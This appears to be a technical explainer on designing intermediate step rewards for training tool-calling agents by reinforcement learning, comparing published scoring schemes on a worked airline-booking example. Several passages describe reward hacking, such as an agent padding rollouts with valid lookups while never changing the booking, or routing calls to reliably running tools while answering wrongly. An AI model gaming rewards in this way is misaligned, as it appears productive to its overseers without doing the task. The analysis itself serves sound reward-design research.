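# Dense intermediate rewards for tool-calling agents

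## How is a tool-calling agent trained, and why pay for intermediate steps?

A tool-calling agent is a language model that can operate software, such as a search engine, a booking database or a code interpreter. Given a request, it makes a series of function calls until it has an answer or has done the job. Developers commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest rule gives a reward only at the end, if the agent completed the task. Many designers add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as a call that runs or a search that finds something relevant, and penalties for errors and repetition. A scheme with many such intermediate rewards is called dense. Designers hope it will speed up learning,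 or make learning possible where the agent almost never succeeds. However, under some dense schemes, the agent can score highest by doing something other than finishing the task.

### One attempt, turn by turn

The model starts with the request and a list of tools, each with a description of the arguments it takes. It writes text that may contain a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Software outside the model executes the call and returns an observation, such as a database record, a page of search results, or an error message. The observation becomes part of the conversation, and the model writes its next output based on the whole history. A turn is one model output and the observation that follows it. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the request to the final answer or the turn limit.

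Rollouts can be long. Zhang's survey of training methods, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7 turns on software tasks.

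*τ-bench* (2024) and its successor *τ²-Bench* (2025) are test suites in which the agent works as a customer-service representative for an airline, among other businesses. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen of the airline tools, and the shorter example below uses four of them. A customer wants to move a New York to Seattle booking to a later flight. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to the database, and in this example the customer has already given it. The attempt below is rollout A.

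| Call | Request | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_user_details` | Customer record, with reservation numbers |
| 2 | `get_reservation_details` | Current flight and date |
| 3 | `search_direct_flight`, origin "NYC" | Error: unknown airport code |
| 4 | `search_direct_flight`, origin "JFK" | List of available flights |
| 5 | The same search, same arguments | The same list |
| 6 | `update_reservation_flights` | Booking changed, task complete |

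The agent succeeds, but clumsily. It confuses a city with an airport in call 3 and corrects the mistake in call 4. Call 5 repeats an earlier call and returns nothing new.

Rollout B, on the same request, is much tidier. It makes twelve calls, all of which run, and none repeats an earlier one. The agent looks up the customer, three reservations and the list of airports, checks the status of two flights, and searches for direct flights on three dates and one-stop flights on two. The attempt then ends without changing the booking.

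### From a reward to an update

An outcome reward is a single payment per rollout for whether the task got done. Here A earns 1 and B earns 0. To learn from those numbers, an algorithm needs some idea of what score to expect. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, skips the second network and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. The result is the advantage of each rollout:

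$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group.

Suppose a group has four attempts, where A succeeds and B and two others fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in A and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the other three. It does not adjust the probabilities of observations because, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, the environment produced them.

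The size of the advantages depends on how rare success is in the group. With two successes out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. With three, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. A single success in a group therefore has a large effect on the update. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes the drawback that the whole positive part of the update then comes from one sample, including its quirks. Rollout A would be such a sample.

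With zero successes, or four, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

### When every attempt fails

That last case is the main argument for rewarding intermediate steps. If the model completes a task 2% of the time and the developer samples a group of eight rollouts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. When they all fail, the outcome reward produces no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. At the rollout length that Hou and colleagues report, each such group uses around 670 turns of computation.

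A success rate of 2% is plausible for long tasks. If an agent gets each turn right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a six-turn task about 74% of the time and a 76-turn task about 2% of the time. Real agents do recover, as A did, so their success rate falls more slowly with task length, but measured rates can be even lower. Hou and colleagues sorted 3,200 software tasks by difficulty for an 8-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 0.5% of the 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones, which together make up almost nine tenths of the training set. At these rates, about 96% of medium groups and 98% of hard groups would contain no success in eight attempts. These shares are higher if tasks within a class vary in difficulty, because the successes are then concentrated in fewer groups.

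Data from *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) show this bunching. On a set of short Python problems, a 1-billion-parameter model earned zero on 83% of its rollouts, and 74% of training groups gave no signal. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 47% of groups would have failed on every rollout, assuming groups of four as in the paper's illustration.

This waste did not stop the model from learning in the same software experiment, although the arithmetic suggests it might. Plain GRPO with only an outcome reward raised the success rate from 0.5% to 10.9% on medium tasks and from 0.2% to 6.4% on hard ones. Occasional successes, plus whatever carried over from one task to another, were enough for the model to start improving.

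A group of rollouts gives no gradient when all of them succeed, as well as when all of them fail. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on tool-calling data and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient. Their plots show that these were mostly prompts on which every rollout already earned full marks. Step rewards for struggling agents don't help with such prompts, and Liu and colleagues skip those that the model has recently got right every time.

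Developers can also deal with all-fail groups in other ways. They can sample more, though at a 2% success rate it takes 35 rollouts to get an even chance of one success. They can discard uninformative groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts a rule that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt, which makes each update meaningful, but the model learns nothing from the discarded tasks. A third option needs a stronger model. Hou and colleagues had a 122-billion-parameter model write a short segment in the middle of a failed rollout, let the weaker model continue from there, and trained on the segments that led to success. Success rates on medium and hard tasks rose to 24.8% and 15.4%, well above plain GRPO, without step rewards.

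Step rewards require little extra work by comparison. A step reward is a bonus or penalty attached to a single turn or call, and the simplest ones need only information that the software already returns, such as whether a call raised an error. Eight failed rollouts with different step rewards no longer tie, so they produce a gradient. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that a failed attempt may contain partly correct work, which a flat reward of zero ignores. Its method gives a failed rollout partial reward based on how closely the rollout's code resembles the code of successful ones. This requires a successful rollout to compare with, so it helps mixed groups more than groups in which every rollout fails.

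### One score for every turn

In the earlier group of four, GRPO assigns A's advantage of +1.73 to all six of its calls. The search with the wrong airport code and the pointless repeat get the same credit as the update that did the job. B opens with the same two lookups as A, but in B they get −0.58. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes this as broadcasting one advantage across every turn and token. The problem looks worse in a long rollout. Zhang gives the example of one wrong call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

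The problem of working out which turns of a rollout caused its success or failure is called credit assignment. An outcome reward ranks A above B but doesn't show which parts of A were good.

These errors tend to average out over many rollouts. Redundant searches turn up in successful and failed rollouts alike, so the updates that make them more likely and less likely roughly cancel, while the update call turns up mostly in successes and keeps being reinforced. But an outcome reward is slow to identify the useful calls, because each one shares its score with every other turn in the attempt. The noise therefore grows with the length of the attempt, and when successes are rare there are few of them to average over. A step reward at call 3 would penalize the bad airport code the first time it happened, provided the reward scored the right thing. A step reward that scores the wrong thing consistently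 pushes training in the wrong direction, and more data won't cancel that error.

### Before the model can make a valid call

Some models fail earlier: they put the call in the wrong format or invent an argument, and never get a useful observation. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, measured this on a two-turn task where the agent searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. Before any training on the task, a 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.056 out of a possible 0.2 for tool execution and matched the correct answer 4.7% of the time. Such a model would earn a bonus for valid calls much more often than a bonus for correct answers.

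Under an outcome reward alone, the model ended training with a tool-execution score of zero and no correct answers. Adding step rewards for tool use raised the tool-execution score to its maximum. All-fail groups can't fully explain the failure under the outcome reward. They produce no gradient and so leave the model unchanged, but this model got worse than it had been at the start, so something in the training run was also unstable.

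Outcome-only training does not generally end this way either. In a larger set of search experiments by Wei and colleagues, the untrained base model produced correctly formatted output about 10% of the time. Training with a reward for correct answers raised that to about 90% under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network to make predictions, and to 53% under GRPO. The model learned the format without a separate reward for it because correct answers required it.

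Developers can also teach the format beforehand by having the model imitate a modest number of good rollouts. Hou and colleagues did this for the older of their two models but found it unnecessary for the newer one, which already handled tool calls. *Reasoning Curriculum*, which works on mathematics, uses no format rewards, on the grounds that they can hinder exploration. The case for rewarding valid calls is strongest for a weak model at the start of training, and it weakens as developers start from better models.

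### Where a step reward enters

Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 0.1 for each tool call that runs, nothing for a call that fails, and a further 1 for completing the task. The designer can use these rewards in training in two ways.

One option is to add up all the rewards in a rollout. Five of A's six calls ran, so A scores 1.5; B scores 1.2. GRPO then uses these totals in place of 1 and 0 and still gives each rollout a single advantage, which is called rollout-level credit. The step rewards break ties between failed attempts, but A's bad search still gets the same advantage as its good one because the total doesn't show which steps earned the reward.

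The other is turn-level credit, where each reward stays at the turn that earned it. *DeepSeekMath* already contained a version for steps of mathematical reasoning. It normalises all the step rewards in a group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. A deduction at call 3 therefore lowers the advantage of calls 1 to 3, but affects calls 4 to 6 only through a small shift in the group average.

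Wei and colleagues go further and compare only calls made from the same point. After A's call 2, they would sample several different third calls, some with a valid airport code and some without, and compute an advantage among those alone. Each turn's final advantage is the sum of its own local advantage, those of later turns, and the outcome advantage, with a discount for distance. Sampling $G$ alternatives at every turn but the last takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts for a task of $K$ turns, or 32,768 for a six-turn task with groups of eight. Every rollout in a group must also have the same number of turns. PPO avoids the branching because its second network estimates the expected return at each point of a single rollout.

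On the two-turn trivia task, where branching adds no overhead, the placement of rewards mattered a lot. The trained agent answered 33.5% of questions correctly when step rewards were summed into one score, and 50.1% when each reward was applied at its own turn. Both versions executed the tool perfectly, so the gain did not come from more valid calls. Two turns is about as short as an agent task can be, though, so this result is weak evidence about an eighty-turn rollout.

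Without discounting, the placement of rewards doesn't change their total. A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1.2 whether the designer sums the rewards or spreads them out. Turn-level credit can help the model find the highest-reward behaviour faster, including when the rewards favour the wrong behaviour.

### Reward gaming and plain failure

Designers of step rewards know that a tool call can run correctly without advancing the task. *StepTool* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a training method that rewards individual tool calls, makes this point explicitly and scores both whether each call succeeds and how much it contributes to the final answer. The concern is what happens when these scores don't reflect actual progress on the task.

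Reward gaming, also known as reward hacking, means earning high reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic case of a boat-racing game in which the agent got points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race. It didn't have to intend to cheat. Training made the circling more frequent because it scored well. Yang and colleagues argue that every added reward component is one more thing for training to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer ways to do so. An agent can still game an outcome reward if the check for task completion is flawed.

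The transcript alone can't show whether rollout B is gaming the reward, because an agent that can't work out how to change a booking might also make twelve sensible lookups and give up. B earns nothing under an outcome reward, but 1.2 under the 0.1 bonus. If the other three rollouts in its group also failed, each stopping after two successful lookups, the scores are 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. B's advantage is then +1.73, the same as A got for completing the task. GRPO's scaling would make it +1.73 even if the bonus were a hundred times smaller. The bonus breaks the tie, as the designers wanted, but the update teaches the model to look things up and leave the booking unchanged.

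Gaming therefore differs from incompetence in how the agent's behaviour changes over training. An incompetent agent produces rollouts like B with or without the bonus because it can't do better, while a gaming agent produces them more and more often because they earn the bonus. The signs of gaming are total reward that climbs while the completion rate stays flat or falls, and a behaviour that grows with the bonus but not in an otherwise identical run without it. The same test applies to the repeated search in A. A single repeat that earns no bonus is just a mistake, but if each search earns 0.1 and the model learns to search five times before every booking, it has started to game the reward even though it still completes the task. The reward curve alone doesn't show this, so anyone training with step rewards has to log task completion separately from total reward.

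## How is a successful tool call scored?

The example above gave the 0.1 bonus to every call that ran without an error, but a designer could use a weaker or stronger check. From the weakest check to the strongest, a call can count as successful if the output parses, if the arguments fit the tool's schema, if the call runs, if it matches a reference solution, or if it changes the database as the task requires. Weak checks take little compute and score every call. The strongest check usually produces only one score per rollout, which makes it an outcome reward.

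### Five checks and what each one misses

Most schemes first check that the output has the right structure, usually JSON (a text format for structured data) between the expected markers, because software can't execute a call it can't parse. A well-formed request to a tool that doesn't exist passes this check, which is a reason to keep the reward for format small. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gave up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 for the content of the calls. With the content range reduced to −1 to 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL V3), a public test of tool calling, fell from 46.2% to 39.5%. Two 3-billion-parameter models lost 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

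A schema is a tool's declaration of its arguments and their types. Checking a call against the schema catches tools that don't exist, missing arguments, and numbers where text belongs. It doesn't catch the bad airport code in rollout A, because "NYC" is text, as the schema requires.

An execution check does catch it, since the airline software returns an error. But A's pointless repeat and all twelve of B's calls pass. When Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, rewarded format, execution and correct answers but left out the schema check, their model learned to exploit this gap. It sent most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, while answering incorrectly.

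A gold call chain is a reference sequence of calls that comes with a training task. For the flight change, it might have four calls: look up the customer, look up the reservation, search for direct flights from JFK, and update the reservation. Comparing B with this chain shows that the update is missing, without running the tools. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a baseline of this kind, which gives a call a score of 1 if its format, tool name and arguments all match the reference and 0 otherwise.

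Looser versions of the gold match accept more calls, including some wrong ones. *ParaAgent* (2026) counts how many of the reference tools the agent ran successfully, matching them by name alone, so an agent that updated the wrong reservation would get full marks. The paper warns that this count measures neither precision nor task completion. Stricter versions reject correct calls that differ from the reference.

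The strongest check compares the final database with the one that a correct solution would leave. A passes and B fails. The check doesn't cover how the agent got there, so an agent that broke the airline's policy by changing the booking without waiting for the customer to agree would also pass. Lookups don't change the database, so checking only its final state gives them no credit. When the task is to answer a question, the equivalent check is whether the final answer is correct, but a lucky guess can pass. *ParaAgent* therefore has a second language model judge whether the tool results support the answer.

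*EnvFactory* (2026) argues that neither the reference chain nor the final state alone is enough to decide whether a rollout was valid. Its reward is a weighted average of a score for each, minus a penalty for long call sequences.

### Partial credit for resembling the reference

Qian and colleagues cut longer rollouts into single turns and score each turn against the gold calls for that turn:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

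Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is the number of tool names that the prediction and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either one. $r_{\text{param}}$ does the same for argument names, summed over the reference calls, and $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the argument values that exactly match the reference. $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total of the three. Including the point for format, the reward ranges from −3 to 4.

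Suppose the gold search has three arguments: origin, destination and date. A's call 3 has the right tool, the right argument names and two of the three values, so it scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 out of 5. This makes $R_{\text{correct}}$ 1.8 and the total 2.8 out of 4, even though the call returned an error. An all-or-nothing match would give this call the same content score as a call to an unrelated tool.

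Qian and colleagues tested whether partial credit helps by training the same models with progressively stricter matching. The table shows the models' accuracy on BFCL V3, in percent.

| Model | Partial credit | Names must match exactly | Whole argument set must match | Everything must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2 | 40.7 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
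| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 36.0 |

Partial credit came out ahead for all three models, though barely for the second. The smallest model gained mostly on requests that no available tool can serve, where the right response is to make no call. It scored 56.4% on these with partial credit and 12.2% with the strictest reward, while its scores on one set of ordinary calls were close (78.0% and 76.4%). The Llama model instead gained on the ordinary calls, scoring 74.4% with partial credit and 52.0% with the strictest reward, and its accuracy on the unanswerable requests hardly changed. Accuracy on multi-turn tasks stayed below 6% in every variant, so these results mainly apply to single calls and provide little evidence about long rollouts.

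*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses a version of this formula to train a model at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, and *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) uses it for small models.

### When a wrong tool should cancel the rest

Because the component scores are added together, high scores on some can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the agent calls `search_onestop_flight` when the reference has `search_direct_flight`, but gets the origin, destination and date right. The call earns 0 for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 3 for the values. Its total is 4 out of 5, the same as for a call to the right tool with one wrong value.

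Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this credit leakage in *MATCH* and fix it with gates. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names also match, and a final 0.3 if the values match too. The one-stop search now scores 0 and the search from "NYC" scores 0.7. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three rewards on the same 4,000 examples and tested it on BFCL V3 and on API-Bank, a test built around 73 tools.

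| Reward | API-Bank (%) | BFCL V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.5 | 42.0 |
| All-or-nothing match | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| ToolRL's additive score | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Gated score | 66.7 | 59.6 |

Gated scoring beat additive scoring by about two points on each test. Some of that gain may come from the gated score also giving format less weight and requiring an exact match on argument names. The gap grew to 6.9 points on API-Bank and 2.8 on BFCL with a method that selects training examples of suitable difficulty.

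Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, multiplies the components instead:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the agent invents a tool name and 1 otherwise, $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of required tools that the agent called, and $S_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy of the arguments, measured in a test copy of the system. These scores are multiplied, so a zero in any of them makes the product zero. Liu then adds up to 1 point for format and up to 1 for using few calls, and subtracts 10 for breaking a financial regulation.

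*ToolRLA* tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 queries from a financial-advice assistant. Multiplying the score's components gave 88% task completion and a 15% rate of tool-call errors, while adding them gave 80% and 22%. A plain success-or-failure reward gave 82% and 21%. Its slight advantage over the additive score conflicts with the results of Qian and colleagues and of *MATCH*. *ToolRLA* is a preprint by a single author with no affiliation, and its benchmark is private, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison.

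Multiplication also has a drawback, because a product of zero doesn't show how close the agent came to succeeding. At the start of reinforcement learning, only 45% of Liu's sampled rollouts had a correctness score above zero, even though the model had already imitated 4,200 good examples. Training raised that share to 78%. A less prepared model would get zeros more often, so the additive score would give it more to learn from.

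### A budget for extra calls

A reward for covering the gold calls is a recall score, and an agent can improve its recall by making more calls. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, report that this makes trained models verbose, and they counter it with a penalty for calls beyond a budget:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5\cdot\frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{gold}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{gold}} \rceil$$

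where $n$ is the number of calls the agent made and $n_{\text{gold}}$ the number in the reference. A task with four gold calls has a budget of six. A and B make six and twelve calls, so A pays nothing and B's term is −0.5. The full reward is

$$R = 0.5R_{\text{validity}} + 0.5R_{\text{coverage}} + 0.15R_{\text{efficiency}} + 0.2R_{\text{name}} + 0.1R_{\text{arg}}$$

Validity gives each call a third of a point if the tool exists, a third if the arguments fit the schema and a third if the call runs without error, then averages the scores over all calls. Coverage is the share of gold calls that the agent made after the calls they depend on. It checks the tool and argument names but not the argument values, so the search from "NYC" would count. $R_{\text{name}}$ is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference, and $R_{\text{arg}}$ is the share of argument values that are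 correct among the matched calls.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each component removed in turn. They tested each version on the multi-turn part of BFCL, on *τ²-Bench*, and on T-Eval, which scores separate skills such as planning and retrieval.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | *τ²-Bench* | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
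| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Budget equal to the gold count | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Only the tool-name and efficiency terms help on every test, and the efficiency term improves the *τ²-Bench* score by just 0.1. In the last row, a penalty that starts at the first extra call did worse on BFCL and *τ²-Bench* than no penalty, which fits the idea that an agent needs a few calls to explore.

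These gaps are a few points, though, and a change unrelated to the reward moved the scores just as much. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different language model, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.6 on BFCL multi-turn instead of 29.0. The table is therefore better evidence for the reward as a whole than for any single component.

### Other routes to the same result

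Many tasks have several correct solutions, but a gold call chain records only one. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a user who wants Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The agent can look up restaurants in the city, then filter them by cuisine and rating in either order and get the same list.

Suppose the reference filters by cuisine first and the agent filters by rating first. Both tools take the list of restaurants, but each has its own second argument. Applied at that turn, ToolRL's formula gives 0 for the tool name, 1/3 for the argument names (one shared out of three) and 1 for the matching list. That is 1.33 out of 4, so $R_{\text{correct}}$ is −1. With the point for format, the total is 0, while the gold call gets 4. If both calls are in the same GRPO group, training lowers the probability of a good step.

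*EnvFactory* notes the same problem with the order of independent lookups and with arguments such as the maximum number of results. Adding a state score reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Abdelaziz and colleagues' coverage score accepts any order that respects the dependencies between calls, but still requires the agent to call the tools in the reference.

TIER drops the reference chain altogether. It scores what the software can check, once for the whole sequence of calls:

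$$R = \frac{R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{10}$$

Correct format is worth 1 point, and a format failure sets all the other scores to zero. The schema check is worth up to 3 points, one each for using only tools that exist, correct argument names, and correct argument types, with a quarter point deducted for each mismatch. An invented tool forfeits all three. Execution earns 1 point only if every call runs. A correct final answer is worth 5 points because, with lower weights, the models passed the other checks without answering correctly. Both restaurant solutions score the full 1.0.

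To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, a set of tasks that need up to six tool calls. The model writes the whole plan at once, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, and software then executes it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each reward. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Reward | All tasks | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
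| Format and answer only | 66.2 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| With execution added | 63.6 | 87.3 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| With schema added | 71.3 | 95.2 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 0 |
| All four (TIER) | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| ToolRL | 67.5 | 90.0 | 14.7 | 24.4 | 0 |

Lost reward for valid alternatives, which Kulkarni and colleagues blame for ToolRL's collapse, can't be the whole explanation. ToolRL had already fallen to 14.7% on two-call tasks, where only one order is possible when the second call needs the result of the first. The reward based only on format and answer doesn't penalise alternative routes, yet it did even worse on two-call tasks.

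Their ToolRL run also did unusually badly on BFCL. Training with ToolRL's reward on DepthBench tasks lowered the model's score from 64.3% to 37.3%, largely because the trained model almost never declined a request that no tool could serve. Qian and colleagues had raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 58.4% on BFCL V3 with the same reward and their own data, and Liu and colleagues reached 57.7% in the *MATCH* comparison. So matching a reference can clearly work, at least for single calls.

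Some of TIER's advantage carries over to other tests. It reached 68.9% on BFCL, against 66.3% with rewards for format and answer alone. On NestFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, it scored 68.4% against ToolRL's 47.6%, even though NestFUL requires an exact match with a reference.

TIER still needs an expected answer for every task, and it has to run every plan the model tries. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes plans can be run repeatedly and safely, with few resources. Flight bookings, for example, require a simulated airline because a trial change to a real reservation may be hard to undo. Abdelaziz and colleagues handle this by giving each rollout an isolated copy of the data.

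### Rollouts A and B under each score

We can compare these schemes on the two rollouts using the four-call reference for the flight change. We assume that B's lookups include the right reservation and date, so B covers three of the four gold calls. For ToolRLA, we define argument accuracy as the share of calls that the software accepts. For TIER, we treat the changed booking as the correct answer.

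| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that run | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per call that runs | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Coverage of the gold calls | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, full reward (maximum 1.3) | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Liu, correctness product | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, full reward (maximum 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Correct final database | 1 | 0 |

An execution bonus ranks B first, however the designer computes it. Every other score in the table ranks A first, but the margins vary a lot. A strict match on the whole chain would give both rollouts 0, because neither consists of exactly the four reference calls.

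The product separates the rollouts by only 0.08. B calls only tools that exist and makes no errors, so nothing triggers the veto. The missing update lowers its score by a quarter. If A had made one more failed search before finding the right code, its product would be 5/7, or 0.71, and B would score higher. ToolRLA's separate reward for using few calls would still put A ahead overall.

Half of TIER's total depends on the answer. Without that part, B would lead by 0.5 to 0.4, because A loses the execution point for an error it later fixed. The all-or-nothing rule makes sense for a plan written in one go, where a failed call ruins everything that depends on it, but it fits less well when the agent can read the error and try again.

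The reward of Abdelaziz and colleagues has no term for finishing the task, and B earns 78% of the maximum without changing the booking. The budget does change which failed rollouts score highest. In the earlier group of failures, where B came first under the 0.1 bonus, the three rollouts that stopped after two lookups now score 1.05 each, slightly more than B. Despite the tiny gap, GRPO would then push the model towards stopping after two lookups.

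A designer who wants B to earn nothing can multiply the share of calls that run by a completion score, which is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if it isn't. A then earns 0.83 and B earns 0. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, similarly rewards tool use only where it succeeds, and only on questions where a comparison before training showed that tools help. However, if every rollout in a group fails, they all tie at zero again.

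## How are errors penalised and recoveries rewarded?

Under most of the scores above, a failed call earns less than a good one. Many designers instead subtract reward for a failure, which changes the incentives even if the gap between good and bad calls stays the same. Suppose a call that runs earns 0.1 and a failed call earns 0. Lowering both by 0.1 makes these rewards 0 and −0.1. B's twelve lookups then earn 0 instead of 1.2, and A's total, with the outcome reward, is 0.9 instead of 1.5. Padding a rollout with lookups no longer increases the reward. But an agent that makes no calls also scores 0, the same as B and more than any failed attempt that contains an error.

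### Four kinds of error

Malformed output fails the parsing check described earlier, and a schema error fails the schema check. In an execution failure, the call passes both checks but the tool returns an error. An invented argument is a value with no basis in the conversation, such as a made-up reservation number. The tool may reject the value, or it may run and change someone else's booking.

One reason to penalise these errors differently is that the agent can't foresee all of them. The prompt contains the call format and the tool list, so the agent can avoid the first two kinds from the start. An execution failure may give it new information. A's error message showed that the airline software required an airport code, and a heavy penalty would discourage the agent from making such discoveries. Some failures also have nothing to do with the agent's choices. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical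 Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, sets the reward to zero after a timeout but adds no penalty.

Invented arguments can do the most damage and are the hardest to detect. A checker can search the conversation for each value, but it has to match equivalent formats, because a literal text search would penalise a correct call that uses "07:00" when the user wrote "7am".

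### Two penalty schedules

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RODS*, train agents in three stages, generating new tasks in the last one as the agent improves. The first stage uses 100 tasks to teach the agent to write valid calls. It gives each turn one of these codes:

| Result of the turn | Code |
|---|---|
| Wrong XML format (the markers around a call) | −3 |
| Schema error, including invalid JSON | −2 |
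| Valid syntax, but the call fails | −1 |
| Valid execution | 0 or 1 |

The codes rank errors by how early they stop a call. Fang and colleagues convert the codes into a score between 0 and 2 for the whole rollout, rather than subtracting them from the reward. The later stages drop the codes and reward the share of the user's successive requests that the agent resolves. Every method in their main comparison went through the same first stage, so the results don't show how much the codes helped.

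Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IACM-RL*, work on conversations in which users change their minds, and their schedule puts the errors in a different order. These are the charges for multi-turn training:

| Error | Charge |
|---|---|
| Same call twice in a row | Sets the rollout's reward to −2.0 |
| Tool outside the available list | −1.0 per call |
| Argument value found in neither the user's messages nor the tool results | −0.8 per value |
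| Return to a value that the user has since replaced | −0.5 each time |
| Duplicate calls beyond twice the required number | −0.5 per excess call |
| More than three calls, with under 30% matching the reference | −0.5 |
| Malformed or empty response | A small penalty (0.3 to 0.5 for malformed output in the earlier single-call stage) |

The agent can offset these penalties by earning up to 2.5 for the share of its calls that match the reference and 0.3 for each distinct call after the first, up to 0.9. It can also earn rewards for completing a chain of dependent calls, asking useful questions and following a change of task.

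*RODS* penalises malformed output more than any other error, while the penalty here is among the smallest. Much of this difference probably comes from the models' starting points. Fang and colleagues use the codes to teach syntax, while Zhu and colleagues start from a model that has already imitated examples from their dataset. Before reinforcement learning, that model made only about 0.6 repeated or unavailable-tool calls per 100.

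The schedule handles the two airline rollouts badly. A's fifth call repeats its fourth, so A gets −2.0 even though A changed the booking. Three of B's twelve calls match the reference, which adds 0.6. B also gets 0.9 for distinct calls and loses 0.5 for low precision, for a total of about 1.0 before any reward for partial chain completion.

Zhu and colleagues trained a version with the format penalty but none of the other rewards or penalties. The full reward raised the average across their tests from 61.0 to 64.0. On *τ²-Bench*, the airline score rose from 26.0 to 38.0 and the retail score from 28.1 to 34.2, but BFCL V3 fell from 65.3 to 63.3. Three runs of the full method had averages between 63.3 and 64.0, so the overall gain is larger than the variation between runs.

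The penalties are harder to credit for this gain. Both versions repeated calls or called unavailable tools at the same rate, 0.1 per 100 on familiar tools and 0.4 on new ones, so the heavy penalties for those errors had no visible effect on how often they happened. The other ablations remove whole groups of rewards. Removing the group with the penalties for invented and outdated values lowered the average to 57.4, but that group also includes the reward for matching the reference. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether 0.8 is a good penalty for an invented value, or whether that penalty helps at all.

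### Keeping penalties small and local

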